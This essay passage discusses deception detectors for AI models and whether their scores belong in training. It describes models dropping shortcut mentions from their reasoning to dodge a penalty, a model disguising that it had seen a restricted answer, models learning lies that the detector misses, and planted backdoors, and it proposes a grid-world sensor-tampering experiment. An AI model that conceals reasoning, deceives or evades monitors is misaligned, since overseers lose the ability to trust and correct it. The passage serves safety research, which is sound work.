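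In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. The penalty, rather than training in general, therefore probably caused the decline.

The incident involved written reasoning rather than activations, and the two may respond differently. A model can drop a sentence from its reasoning and still produce the same solution, so it could easily avoid the penalty. Activations carry out the computation, so changing them may reduce performance, though the attacks on language-model detectors showed that the size of the reduction varies. Google's case shows that a developer can apply such a penalty by accident, but not how much activations would have changed if they had been penalized.

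Activations may remain informative even when the written reasoning no longer is. akulakov's *claude mythos preview hides its reasoning* reports that Anthropic analyzed earlier versions of that model and found internal features for concealment and strategic manipulation active during several incidents in which the written reasoning looked clean. In one incident, the model accidentally came across a restricted answer and widened its stated uncertainty to disguise this. The reasoning wasn't entirely clean in that case, since the article quotes the model describing the interval there as "tight but not implausibly tight". A few incidents also don't show how often the same features are active when nothing is wrong.

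### Keeping detectors out of training

Google gives the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The same policy makes sense for detectors that use activations or attribution. If a detector's score isn't used in training or selection, those processes at least don't put the pressure on it that an attacker would apply deliberately. Cundy and Gleave recommend a less strict rule, which lets developers train with a detector if they keep additional monitors out of the process to check whether the model has adapted.

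A held-back detector adds more when it misses different models from the first detector. Suppose two detectors each miss 20% of deceptive models. If their misses are independent, only 4% of deceptive models escape both, but if they miss the same models, the second detector adds nothing. Two probes on the same layer will probably miss the same models more often than a probe and a method such as functional attribution. Similarly, Noppel and colleagues' forgeries carried over best between similar kinds of saliency map.

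The main objection to a ban on using detectors in training is that it wastes a useful signal. Cundy and Gleave's model became largely honest when the detector was accurate enough, even though the reward still favoured undetected lies. A penalty for straying from an honest reference model also helped. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero, but with a weak penalty about 90% of answers were lies that the detector missed. They also cite Papadatos and Freedman, who used a linear probe to make a language model less sycophantic. A developer who refuses to use detectors in training might end up with a more deceptive model, though its deception would be easier to detect.

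That objection is reasonable when the developer can verify the detector's accuracy. Cundy and Gleave knew which answers were lies because the correct facts were in the prompt. When human reviewers can't recognise the deception, the developer doesn't know what share of lies the detector catches, and in Cundy and Gleave's results a fairly small drop in that share turned mostly honest models into mostly deceptive ones. They are also unsure how the method would work on much larger models, since their tests found no clear trend with size. Detectors tend to improve as models grow, but a larger model may need fewer examples to learn what the detector misses, and developers of reasoning models increasingly use weak penalties for straying from the reference model.

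It is also hard to keep a detector held back, because any response to an alarm selects for models that don't raise one. The developer can limit this by using the detector only for a final decision to release or abandon a model, but a company that has spent heavily on a model will be tempted to fix it and test again. Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from looking for flaws in the detector. A developer could let auditors examine it privately, or publish the method and hold back only the trusted examples and the threshold. Publishing would reveal more to an attacker who wanted to plant a backdoor, so a developer worried about both deceptive models and attackers can't choose the best policy for each.

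### An experiment that could settle the disagreement

In 2024, Jenner proposed an experiment to test whether training a model against an anomaly detector teaches it to stop tampering with measurements or only to evade the detector. A larger version of that experiment could also show how well backdoors stand in for unplanned deception.

Christiano's toy version of the vault would be a suitable setting. A robot moves around a grid containing rocks, two cameras and a diamond on a pressure plate. Later, a thief wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the edge. The simulation records where the diamond really is, so researchers always know whether the sensors are misleading. They could reward the robot for good sensor readings and keep the training runs in which it learned to tamper with the sensors on its own. For comparison, they would plant the same tampering as a backdoor in other copies,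 some with a detection penalty and some without.

The researchers would fix all the detectors in advance. They would split the runs with unplanned tampering into three groups, according to whether a detector's score was unused, used to help select models, or included in the reward. In each group they would measure how well that detector and several held-back ones recognised the tampering, and how often the robot still tampered.

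If detectors found unplanned tampering about as easily as an ordinary backdoor when no score had entered training, planted backdoors would be a fair substitute for it in tests, and keeping detectors out of training would be well worth the trouble. If they missed the tampering even then, success against backdoors would be little evidence that they can detect deception, even if a clever attacker had planted the backdoors. The group in which scores only selected models would show how many rounds of testing a detector can go through before passing it becomes weak evidence that a model isn't tampering. A grid world is far simpler than a language model, so the researchers would then need to repeat the experiment on models that write code or reports, using tasks where they can check the truth independently.
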